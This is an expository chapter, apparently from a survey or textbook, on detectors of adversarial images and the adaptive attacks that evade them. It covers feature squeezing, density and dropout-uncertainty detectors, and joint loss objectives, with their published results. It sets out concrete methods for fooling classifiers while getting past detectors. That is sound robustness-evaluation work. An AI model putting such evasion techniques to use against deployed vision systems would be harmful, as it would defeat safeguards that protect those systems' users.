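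PCA on a network's hidden layers did no better than PCA on pixels. Li and Li applied a linear classifier to the principal components of each convolutional layer's activations and accepted an image only if every classifier in the chain accepted it. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples from an early attack with no false positives. Each classifier needs a false positive rate near zero because every stage in the chain rejects more clean images.

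Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST while rejecting 37% of clean ones, and caught 56% on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 40%. If five independent stages each rejected 37% of clean images, the chain would reject 90% of them. Carlini and Wagner measured overall false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. They didn't test on ImageNet, which Li and Li had used, but noted that other work had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack.

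### Abnormal confidence and abnormal closeness to the boundary

Detectors that examine the classifier's output often rely on one of two patterns, which Tramèr and colleagues trace to the design of standard attacks. PGD raises its loss until it runs out of steps, so its images usually have abnormally high confidence in the wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. A little random noise often restores the correct label. Clean images usually fall between these extremes.

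Neither pattern is necessary. An attacker doesn't need the highest possible confidence and can stop PGD earlier or aim for a chosen confidence. An attacker with a fixed budget also doesn't need the smallest change, since any change within the budget is allowed. Raising $\kappa$ moves the image away from the boundary, and averaging the loss over random noise with EOT makes the wrong label stable under that noise.

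A linear classifier with two classes shows how closely confidence and stability can be related. Let $m = w\cdot x + b$ be the gap between the two logits. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $d = |m|/\|w\|_2$. If a detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, the label flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an image at distance 0.05 flips 31% of the time and one at distance 0.3 flips about once in 700 tries. Both the confidence and the flip rate depend only on $d$, so an attacker who gives the image a typical clean confidence also gives it a typical flip rate. Deep networks are not linear, so the attacker has to check both. The detector by Roth and colleagues responds to both patterns, and attacks on it copy the logits of a clean image, as a later section explains.

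Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how much harder an attack becomes when it must also hide an unusual output. They measured how far a CIFAR-10 classifier's predicted probabilities were from uniform, then required adversarial images to stay close to the average for clean images.

| Allowed distance from the clean average | Attacks that succeeded | Average $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 |
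| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 |

They concluded that an attacker can get past this detector, but only by changing the image more. Their search also appears to have been weak. Any image that meets the quarter-deviation limit also meets the half-deviation limit, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often under the looser limit. This search succeeded 63% of the time under the looser limit and 70% under the tighter one, so it missed solutions that existed. Attackers can probably evade the detector with smaller changes than the table suggests.

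### Comparing predictions before and after a transformation

Detectors that compare predictions before and after a transformation assume that the transformation removes adversarial perturbations but preserves the content of clean images. An attacker therefore needs an image that the classifier mislabels in the same way before and after the transformation.

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, can use two simplified copies of an image at once. One copy has fewer colour levels, and the other is smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The score is then the largest $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute differences across classes) between any two of the model's three lists of probabilities, one for the original image and one for each copy. The detector was 99.74% accurate on a balanced MNIST test set made with two weak attacks.

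He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each transformation separately and then the whole detector. They sampled 100 test images from each dataset and kept those the classifier labelled correctly. For the whole detector, they modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to give equal weight to gradients from the classifier's output on the original image and on the smoothed copy. Reducing the colour levels removes gradient information, so they left the reduced-colour copy out of the gradient but included it when computing the detector's score. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept only images that scored below the detector's threshold.

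The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ change was 0.601, compared with 0.214 without a defence. The attacked images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for clean images. On average, the detector therefore rated the adversarial images as less suspicious than the originals, which no choice of threshold could fix.

The detector forced attacks on MNIST to make larger changes, averaging 4.76 compared with 1.38 with no defence. Carlini and Wagner had judged that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at about 3.8, though He et al. considered even the larger changes very small. The CIFAR-10 attack is therefore better evidence that the signature can be removed.

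An attacker may not need to model the transformations. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the detector on both datasets by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar detector that adapts its transformation to each image's entropy. Entropy is low for simple images such as handwritten digits and high for detailed photographs. The detector's filter reduces low-entropy images to two intensity levels per colour channel, medium-entropy images to four and high-entropy images to six, and also smooths the high-entropy ones. If the classifier labels the filtered image differently, the detector rejects the original. Against the oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack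 on MNIST, it caught 98.89% of adversarial images and rejected 0.90% of clean ones.

Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter. They changed the Carlini-Wagner search to also require that the image and its filtered copy receive the same label. The attack succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 MNIST images, and they concluded that the detector makes attacks harder.

A better attack may succeed on well over 67% of images. The requirement is a yes-or-no condition, which rules out unsuitable images but gives gradient descent no direction towards suitable ones. An attacker could instead use BPDA to send gradients through the filter, because the filter's output is meant to stay close to its input. The test also covered only MNIST, where most images are simple enough for the filter to reduce them to two grey levels and skip the smoothing. He et al. had already defeated feature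 squeezing on every MNIST image, although it used a smoothed copy as well as two grey levels. The two detectors are not identical, but this result suggests that the attack failed on the remaining 33% because of its search rather than because the detector is robust.

Combining detectors that rely on different signatures may not make them much harder to fool. Warren He and colleagues joined three detectors (two trained networks and the activation-density detector of Feinman and colleagues) and rejected an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ change needed to defeat all three was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. Images made to fool either of the trained networks also fooled the density detector more than 90% of the time, so combining them added little. A combination would be more promising if removing one signature made another easier to detect.

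### A worked case: two tests that pull in opposite directions

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector on that idea. They started from the fact that random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, but a gradient-based attack can change it in very few steps.

These facts are compatible in high dimensions. An ImageNet photograph resized to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total $L_2$ length of about 39, but its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about 0.1. If the boundary is roughly flat and lies 0.5 away, the noise would have to reach five standard deviations in that direction to cross it. An attack moves directly toward the boundary by following the gradient.

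The detector applies one test for each fact and rejects the image if it fails either.

- **Noise test.** Add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the image and compute $\Delta = \|F(x)-F(x+\eta)\|_1$, the change in the class probabilities. Reject the image if $\Delta$ is too large.
- **Step-count test.** Run an attack on the image and count the steps until the label changes. Reject the image if the count is too high. The detector does this once for a chosen target label and once for any other label.

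The noise test catches images just across the boundary, and the step-count test catches images deep inside the wrong class. Yu and colleagues found that when an attacker optimised against the noise test alone, $\Delta$ fell to clean levels after about 100 optimisation steps, but the step count rose at about the same point. They concluded that an attacker can't easily satisfy both tests.

To check this, they wrote an attack with the loss $\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$. Here $t$ is the target label, CE is cross-entropy, $s$ is a step size, and $\delta_y$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy for label $y$ at $x'$.

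| Term | Formula | What minimising it does |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $\mathrm{CE}(F(x'),\,p^{\text{adv}})$ | Makes the classifier choose $t$ |
| $L_2$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\lVert F(x')-F(x'+\eta)\rVert_1$ | Passes the noise test |
| $L_3$ | $\mathbb{E}_{y'\neq t}\,\mathrm{CE}(F(x'-s\,\delta_{y'}),\,y')$ | Lets one step towards another label $y'$ nearly reach it |
| $L_4$ | $-\mathrm{CE}(F(x'+s\,\delta_t),\,t)$ | Lets one step away from $t$ change the label |

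The vector $p^{\text{adv}}$ contains the clean image's probabilities with the entries for the true label and $t$ swapped. If the classifier gave a clean cat image 90% for cat and 2% for truck, the attack aims for 2% cat and 90% truck. Using these target probabilities avoids the overconfidence of ordinary PGD. Yu and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradients of $L_3$ and $L_4$, and set $\lambda$ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 so that nearly every attack still fooled the classifier.

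With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the detector caught at least 49% of these attacks on ImageNet at an FPR of 20%, and at least 26% at an FPR of 10%. Feature squeezing caught almost none. Changing the attack's learning rate only changed which test caught it. For the cross-entropy version, at an FPR of 20%, going from the lowest learning rate to the highest cut the share of images caught by the noise test alone from 59% to 7%, but raised the targeted step-count test's share from 21% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 37% of attacks at an FPR of 20%. Yu and colleagues warned that CIFAR-10 fits their two assumptions poorly and advised against using the detector where the assumptions fail.

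They also tried a gradient-free attack, untargeted attacks and an exact calculation of the gradients that BPDA approximates. None did much better. They suggested that their main attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected instead that the attack was weak. Its four loss terms are hard to minimise together, and with a single weight $\lambda$, the term that fools the classifier could easily dominate the other three. The researchers also noticed an odd gap in the results for oblivious attacks on ImageNet. At an FPR of 10%, 8.5% of attacks using the cross-entropy loss went undetected, against 32% of attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss, although the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other.

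The gap came from the code, which implemented PGD without taking the sign of the gradient or normalising it in any other way. The size of a cross-entropy gradient can be close to 1 when two labels are almost tied, but $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, so without the sign an attack starting from a confident prediction barely moves. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the sign out on purpose.

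The detector's own step-count test also omitted the sign. The count is meant to measure distance to the boundary, but without the sign it also depends on the gradient's size, so two images equally far from the boundary can get very different counts. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have been stronger with standard PGD.

Their attack dropped the four-term loss. They reasoned that a highly confident adversarial image would pass the noise test, that an image near the boundary would pass the step-count test, and that some image on the line between the clean and adversarial images might pass both. Points on that line are

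$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

so $x_0$ is the clean image and $x_1$ the adversarial one. Every point stays within the budget, because its distance from $x$ is $\alpha$ times that of $x'$. At first they tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ for each image. This took several minutes per image, since every check runs the detector's internal attack, and it sometimes missed solutions with $\alpha$ below $10^{-4}$. A binary search fixed both problems:

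1. Run 100 steps of PGD, with the sign operator, to produce a highly confident adversarial image $x'$. Set the lower limit for $\alpha$ to 0 and the upper limit to 1.
2. Test the image at the midpoint of the two limits.
3. If it passes the noise test but fails the step-count test, it is too far inside the wrong class, so lower the upper limit to the midpoint.
4. If it fails the noise test but passes the step-count test, it is too close to the boundary, so raise the lower limit to the midpoint.
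5. If it passes both, stop. If it fails both, generate a new $x'$ and start again.

The paper prints the updates in steps 3 and 4 the other way round. That would move the search in the wrong direction, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check them. Fourteen halvings are enough to bring $\alpha$ below $10^{-4}$.

The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. These results use the budget Yu and colleagues chose, 0.1, which is about three times the usual 8/255 and which they noted often produces visible distortion. The final change can be much smaller than the budget allows, though, because the search moves back towards the clean image.

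A usable detector has to accept most clean images, so its thresholds leave a range of images that pass both tests, even though, as Yu and colleagues found, passing one makes it harder to pass the other. A clean photograph of a truck is usually stable under noise and a few gradient steps from another label, so an image labelled "truck" can have both properties. The attacker only has to find such an image near a photograph of something else. Yu and colleagues did not find these images with their four-term loss, and they mistook that failure for evidence that the images were rare.

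## Writing one objective that covers classifier and detector

When a detector provides a usable gradient, the attacker can often write a joint objective, a single function whose optimum is an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was. Yu and colleagues attacked their own detector with a sum of four loss terms and missed images that a simpler method found easily.

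### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

One of the ten detectors can be attacked with an ordinary classifier objective, because the detector is part of the classifier. Grosse and colleagues train a classifier with $N$ classes, attack every training image, give all the altered images a new label $N+1$, and train a second network on the original and altered images. This network has a logit for "adversarial" as well as one for each ordinary class. A targeted Carlini-Wagner attack tries to raise the target's logit above all the others, including the "adversarial" one, so it can't succeed without evading detection. This attack succeeded on every MNIST image and raised the average $L_2$ change only from 2.05 to 2.26.

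Gong and colleagues train a similar detector as a separate network and leave the classifier unchanged. To attack both networks, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one artificial classifier $G$ with $N+1$ classes. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. The extra class should win exactly when $Z_D$ is positive, so its score should be above the classifier's top logit in that case and below it otherwise. The first $N$ scores of $G$ are simply the classifier's own logits. For the extra class, multiplying the top logit by $Z_D+1$ gives the right behaviour:

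$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{1\le j\le N} Z_F(x)_j$$

Suppose the classifier's logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. If $Z_D = 0.5$, the extra class scores (1 + 0.5) × 4 = 6, which is more than the cat logit of 4, so $G$ labels the image "adversarial". If $Z_D = -0.25$, the extra class scores (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3, so $G$ labels the image "cat", as the classifier does.

The attacker then runs the Carlini-Wagner attack with $G$ in place of the logits $Z$. If the target is dog, the loss is the highest competing score minus dog's score, which is 6 − 2 = 4 when the detector rejects the image and 4 − 2 = 2 when it accepts. The loss drops below zero only when dog outscores every other class, including the extra one, meaning the classifier outputs "dog" and the detector accepts the image.

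The formula puts the detector's threshold at $Z_D = 0$, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. To attack a detector whose threshold $\varphi$ was chosen for a particular FPR, the attacker should replace $Z_D$ with $Z_D - \varphi$.

The formula also works only if the top logit is positive. If the logits are −1, −3 and −4 and $Z_D = 0.5$, the extra class scores −1.5, which is below −1, so $G$ accepts an image that the detector rejects. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the attacker can add 5 to get back to 4, 2 and 1. The attacker can also score the extra class as $Z_D + \max_j Z_F(x)_j$, which is correct whatever the sign of the logits. In this example it gives −0.5, which is above −1, so $G$ rejects the image too.

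### Keeping the loss on one scale

Carlini and Wagner designed $G$ to be mostly linear in the two networks' logits because no single constant $c$ works throughout the search if the size of the loss gradient varies by several orders of magnitude, as it does with softmax probabilities.

If the objective used the detector's probability instead of its logit, it would be hard to optimize with a fixed $c$. At a detector logit of 10, the probability of "adversarial" is 0.99995, and its slope with respect to the logit is only about 0.00005. At a logit of 0 the slope is 0.25, more than 5,000 times steeper. An attack that starts from a confidently rejected image would barely change it, and a $c$ large enough to fix that would be far too large near the threshold.

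With $G$, the attack on Gong and colleagues' detector succeeded on every MNIST image. The average $L_2$ change was 2.31, about 13% more than for the unprotected network. The same detector had caught 98% of oblivious attacks. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Grosse and colleagues claimed that their defence worked on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tested both defences on that dataset and found that they rejected 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of attacks. Evading them raised the distortion by less than 5%.

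The same function defeated the inner-layer detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* on CIFAR-10, although that detector had 99% success against simple attacks. The average change to an image rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the larger change, spread over 3,072 pixel values, is still typically about one step per value on the 0 to 255 scale. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adding a second neural network was the least effective approach they tested.

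### Adding the detector's score to the loss

Many evaluators use a weighted sum instead of a combined classifier. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* includes an early example, in which the attacker maximises

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x,y) + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}(x,1)$$

Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy for the true label, $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's cross-entropy for the label "adversarial", and $\sigma$ sets the balance between them. The attack takes the sign of each gradient before combining them, which removes the difference in scale between the gradients. Where the two signs agree, a pixel moves by the full step $\alpha$. Where they disagree and $\sigma$ is below 0.5, it moves by only $\alpha(1-2\sigma)$, in the direction that increases $J_{\text{cls}}$.

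With a budget of 1/255 and $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, this attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and the detector's accuracy to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. The researchers then retrained the detector on attacks with randomly chosen values of $\sigma$, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ they tried. This test used the same type of attack as the retraining, so it shows little about other attacks. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector on a fixed set of attacks, as Gong and colleagues did, so their result doesn't directly cover the retrained version.

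Weighted sums remain common in 2026. *GeoDetect* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that link images and text, multiplies the detector's score by a weight $\zeta$ and subtracts the result from the main attack loss. *USAD* subtracts its detection statistic without a weight. As printed, the classification part of its objective is summed over all the images in a batch, while the statistic is one number for the whole batch, so the classification part may dominate in a large batch.

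A weighted sum can fail even if the attacker optimises it perfectly. Suppose the budget allows only three altered images. The table gives each image's lead (the wrong label's logit minus the true label's) and its detector score, where a positive score means rejection. The attacker maximises the lead minus $\lambda$ times the score.

| Image | Lead | Detector score | Objective, $\lambda=0.5$ | Objective, $\lambda=2$ | Outcome |
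|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | Mislabelled but rejected |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | Mislabelled and accepted |
| C | −3 | −8 | 1 | 13 | Accepted but labelled correctly |

Only B is a successful attack, yet the objective is highest for A when $\lambda = 0.5$ and for C when $\lambda = 2$. No weight ranks B first, because B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.8 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.57. The sum keeps increasing with confidence and inconspicuousness far beyond what the attack needs, so a large surplus on one condition can make up for failing the other.

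Capping each part at the level the attack needs fixes this. If the attacker maximises $\min(\text{lead}, 1) - \lambda\max(\text{score}, 0)$, then A gets $1-4\lambda$, B gets 1 and C gets −3, so B has the highest value for any positive $\lambda$. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that several published evaluations used inconsistent losses, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a successful attack. The combined classifier $G$ avoids the problem when its top logit is positive, because its loss is then negative only if the image meets both conditions.

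The best weight is also hard to know in advance. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* tried eleven values of $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 and named only 0.3 and 0.4 as defeating both networks at once. An evaluator should therefore try many weights and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

Running several attack algorithms does not replace this. *GraphRectify* (2026), on transferring detectors between neural networks, uses four detector-aware attacks with 1 to 100 steps, one of which replaces cross-entropy with a logit margin. This is a good check on the search, but all four attacks share the same basic objective, so a badly balanced detector term could weaken all of them.

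### Kernel density: a penalty that stops at a typical value

Some detectors output a score but have no logit that can serve as an extra class. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed two such scores in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They assumed that adversarial images lie away from the region natural images occupy, and that this is easier to see in a network's last hidden layer, where the classes are better separated than in the pixels.

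Their density score measures how close an image's last-layer activations $a(x)$ are to those of the training images $X_t$ that share its predicted label $t$:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a(x)-a(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each nearby training image contributes almost 1 to the sum, and each distant one contributes almost nothing. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines what counts as near. The detector rejects images with low density. (Carlini and Wagner's printed version of the formula omits the minus sign, which would make distant images look typical, so anyone reimplementing the detector should follow the original.)

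Feinman and colleagues combined this score with an uncertainty score and reported AUCs of 85% to 93% on standard tasks. They included noisy images among the harmless ones, which makes the test harder, but the attacks were oblivious.

One of their own experiments suggests how the density score could fail. They ran an iterative attack on several MNIST images and plotted the density at each step. The density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. An attack on the classifier alone can therefore move an image toward the activations typical of its new label. On CIFAR-10, the density score failed even without an adaptive attack, since most adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

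On MNIST the detector did catch the standard attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty $\ell_2$ to their usual loss $\ell$:

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

The constant $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ on the training images, so the penalty is zero once the image has a higher density than half of them. The search then doesn't distort the image further just to make it more typical. The logarithm keeps the scale manageable. If one training image dominates the sum, $-\log K$ is roughly the squared distance to it divided by $\sigma^2$, plus a constant, so its gradient stays useful even far away. Without the logarithm, the density would be nearly zero and almost flat for a distant image.

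They ran the attack in two phases:

1. Run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack to get an image that fools the classifier. The detector usually rejects it.
2. Start from that image and minimise the objective with the penalty, using a new value of $c$.

Splitting the search lets the attacker use one constant for changing the label and another for evading the detector. To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images, fewer than 5% of the total.

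The attack worked on MNIST, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people begin to notice. The detector may be weaker than this increase implies, because a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images would accept densities well below the median, so an attacker who aimed for the threshold might need a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference between the datasets to the detector's resemblance to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Earlier work had found that a similar method made MNIST harder to attack.

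### Dropout uncertainty: when the first attack fails

The uncertainty score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Feinman and colleagues keep dropout on when classifying, run the same image through the network many times and measure how much the predicted probabilities vary. With $L$ random passes $F_1,\dots,F_L$, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

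This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. If every pass gives the same probabilities, $U$ is 0. If half the passes give 100% cat and half give 100% dog, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so $U$ is 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes and rejected images with $U$ above $\tau = 0.02$. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of simple attacks while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean images. It caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's own oblivious attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so they needed an adaptive attack on both datasets.

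Their first attempt reused the combined classifier and scored the extra class as

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (1+U(x)-\tau)\cdot\max_i Z(x)_i$$

This function gives the correct verdict for every image with a positive top logit, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to $U$ depending on probabilities rather than logits. The gradient of $U$ varies too much for any single $c$ to work, so gradient descent rarely reached a successful image.

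The formula also limits the margin by which an attacker's image can pass the detector. Since $U$ can't be negative, the extra class always scores at least 98% of the top logit. With a top logit of 10, the target can lead the extra class by at most 0.2, however stable the image is, so a new set of random passes could easily push the image back over the threshold.

Their second attack left $U$ out of the objective. The score is low when the random networks agree, so the attacker can simply make them all confidently choose the target. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ networks $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, each with its own fixed selection of switched-off units, and summed the usual logit loss over them:

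$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is the same averaging over randomness as EOT. Every term is a difference of logits, so the gradient stays on a usable scale.

Even if every network chooses the target, $U$ may exceed the threshold. Suppose half the networks give the target a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, with one competing class taking the rest. Then $U$ is 0.045, more than twice the threshold. A larger $\kappa$ can bring the target probabilities closer together by pushing all of them toward 1.

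The attack with the new loss succeeded on 98% of attempts. The average change was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change was still imperceptible, but it was about five times the change needed without the detector. No other detector in the study increased the required change on CIFAR-10 as much, and Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. It was probably harder to fool because an image that fools many random versions of a network must be nearly good enough to fool networks the attacker can't see.

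| Detector | Objective | Dataset | Average $L_2$ change, without and with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Attack the retrained network | MNIST | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Combined classifier $G$ | MNIST | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | Combined classifier $G$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Capped penalty, two phases | MNIST | 2.05 → 3.81 |
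| Dropout uncertainty | Loss summed over random networks | MNIST | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Loss summed over random networks | CIFAR-10 | About 5 times larger, to 1.1 |

Carlini and Wagner attacked the same dropout detector twice, changing only the loss. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector caught 60% of white-box attacks.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training: a reasonable loss with the wrong optimum

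Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, built adaptive attacks into their detectors' training. They train one detector $h_k$ for each class $k$, which should give high scores to clean images of that class and low scores to attacked images of any other class:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\notin \text{class }k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{class }k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big]$$

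The detector's parameters are $\theta_k$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy for the labels 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). The training is asymmetrical because PGD alters only the images from other classes. These images don't also have to fool the classifier, so each detector trains against an attacker with more freedom than a real one would have.

Yin and colleagues use the detectors in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier chooses a label $k$, and the system rejects the image if $h_k(x)$ is below a threshold. The generative system uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

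They reported that, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, an attacker needed an average $L_2$ change of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 to get nearly every image past the generative system. They compared these with 3.68 and 1.1 for dropout, but cautioned that their distortion measurements were imprecise. They count clean images as the positives, so the "false positive rate" in their tables is the share of attacks that go undetected.

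To attack the integrated system, they first adapted $G$, using the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. The search stalled, with the classifier's highest wrong-class logit switching between positive and negative while the detector score stayed strongly negative, so the system rejected the inputs.

This may happen because the objective requires a positive top logit. Suppose the classifier already mislabels the image with a top logit $z$, and the best detector score is −20. The extra class scores $21z$, so the loss is $21z - z = 20z$. Lowering $z$ by 1 cuts the loss by 20, while raising the detector score by 1 cuts it only by $z$. Gradient descent therefore tends to shrink the logit. Once $z$ is negative, $21z$ is less than $z$, so the extra class no longer has the highest score and the loss is zero, even though the detector still rejects the image.

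Yin and colleagues replaced this loss with a simpler one, which the attacker maximises:

$$L(x',y) = \begin{cases} \max_{i\ne y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y & \text{if } f(x') = y \\ \max_{i\ne y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack first makes the classifier give a wrong label, then raises the highest detector score among the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the second step doesn't match the system's rule, which uses only the detector for the predicted label. Suppose an altered cat image gets the label "dog", with detector scores of −6 for dog and −1 for truck. The loss rises fastest if the attacker raises the truck score. But even if that score reaches 3, the system checks the dog detector and rejects the image, so the attack has used its limited perturbation budget on a detector that doesn't affect the decision.

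An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the current label. Tramèr and colleagues decided against it, since work on the dog detector would be wasted if the label later switched to truck. Instead they fixed a target $t$ from the start and measured its lead over the other labels:

$$m_t(x') = Z(x')_t - \max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i$$

The attack maximises this lead until it reaches a small margin $\kappa$, then maximises the target's detector score $h_t(x')$. If the lead drops below $\kappa$, the attack goes back to raising it. A larger lead wouldn't help, because the system doesn't use the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, this reduced the integrated system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

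Against the generative system, Yin and colleagues had maximised only $\max_{i\ne y} h_i(x')$. This loss is inconsistent, because raising every detector's score by the same amount increases it without changing the predicted label. If cat scores 5 and dog scores 2, adding 10 to both raises the loss from 2 to 12, and the system still predicts "cat". Tramèr and colleagues again chose a target class, raised its detector's lead over the other detectors until it reached $\kappa$, and then raised its score. Robust accuracy at an FPR of 5% fell from 55% to 37%.

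These attacks weakened the defence but did not defeat it completely. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected it to resist them, and they praised the original evaluation for its simplicity and for testing the detectors separately. They doubted that a better attack would lower the accuracy much further, since using 200 steps and ten random restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. As in other robust models, maximising a detector's score produced recognisable images of its class.

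Still, 37% is lower than the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, and the generative system needs about ten times as much computation as a single classifier to label an image. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the detectors' training may be partly responsible, because it teaches the detectors for the wrong classes to give attacked images low scores but doesn't teach the detector for the true class to keep giving them high ones. They think training all the detectors on attacked images might produce a stronger defence.

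## Alternating between the classifier and the detector when their gradients conflict

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detectors of Yin and colleagues by switching between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues turned this kind of switching into a general method that needs no weight between the two goals. With a weighted sum, the attacker minimises $L(f,x',t)+\lambda g(x')$, where $L(f,x',t)$ is the classifier's loss for the target label $t$ and $g(x')$ is the detector's score, and a good value of $\lambda$ may not exist.

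### How narrow the range of good weights can be

Suppose an image has only two pixel values. At the current point, the gradient of the classifier's loss is $a=(2,0)$ and the gradient of the detector's score is $b=(-3,1)$. The attacker wants to lower both the loss and the score. A small move $d$ changes the loss by about $a\cdot d$ and the score by about $b\cdot d$, so the move $-a$ lowers the loss by 4 but raises the score by 6. With $\lambda=1$, the two gradients add up to $(-1,1)$. Moving against that sum, by $(1,-1)$, lowers the score by 4 but raises the loss by 2.

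The gradients conflict here because $a\cdot b=-6$ is negative. In that case, a move against $a+\lambda b$ lowers both quantities only if

$$\frac{-a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2} < \lambda < \frac{\|a\|^2}{-a\cdot b}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ has to lie between 0.6 and 0.667. If the detector's gradient is ten times smaller, $(-0.3, 0.1)$, at a later point, the range becomes 6 to 6.67, so no single weight works at both points. A search can still succeed even if one quantity rises for a while, but it can also stall or drift. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the attacker can't calculate the right range in advance, because it depends on the adversarial image the search is meant to find. In the worst case, the attacker would have to retune $\lambda$ during a single search.

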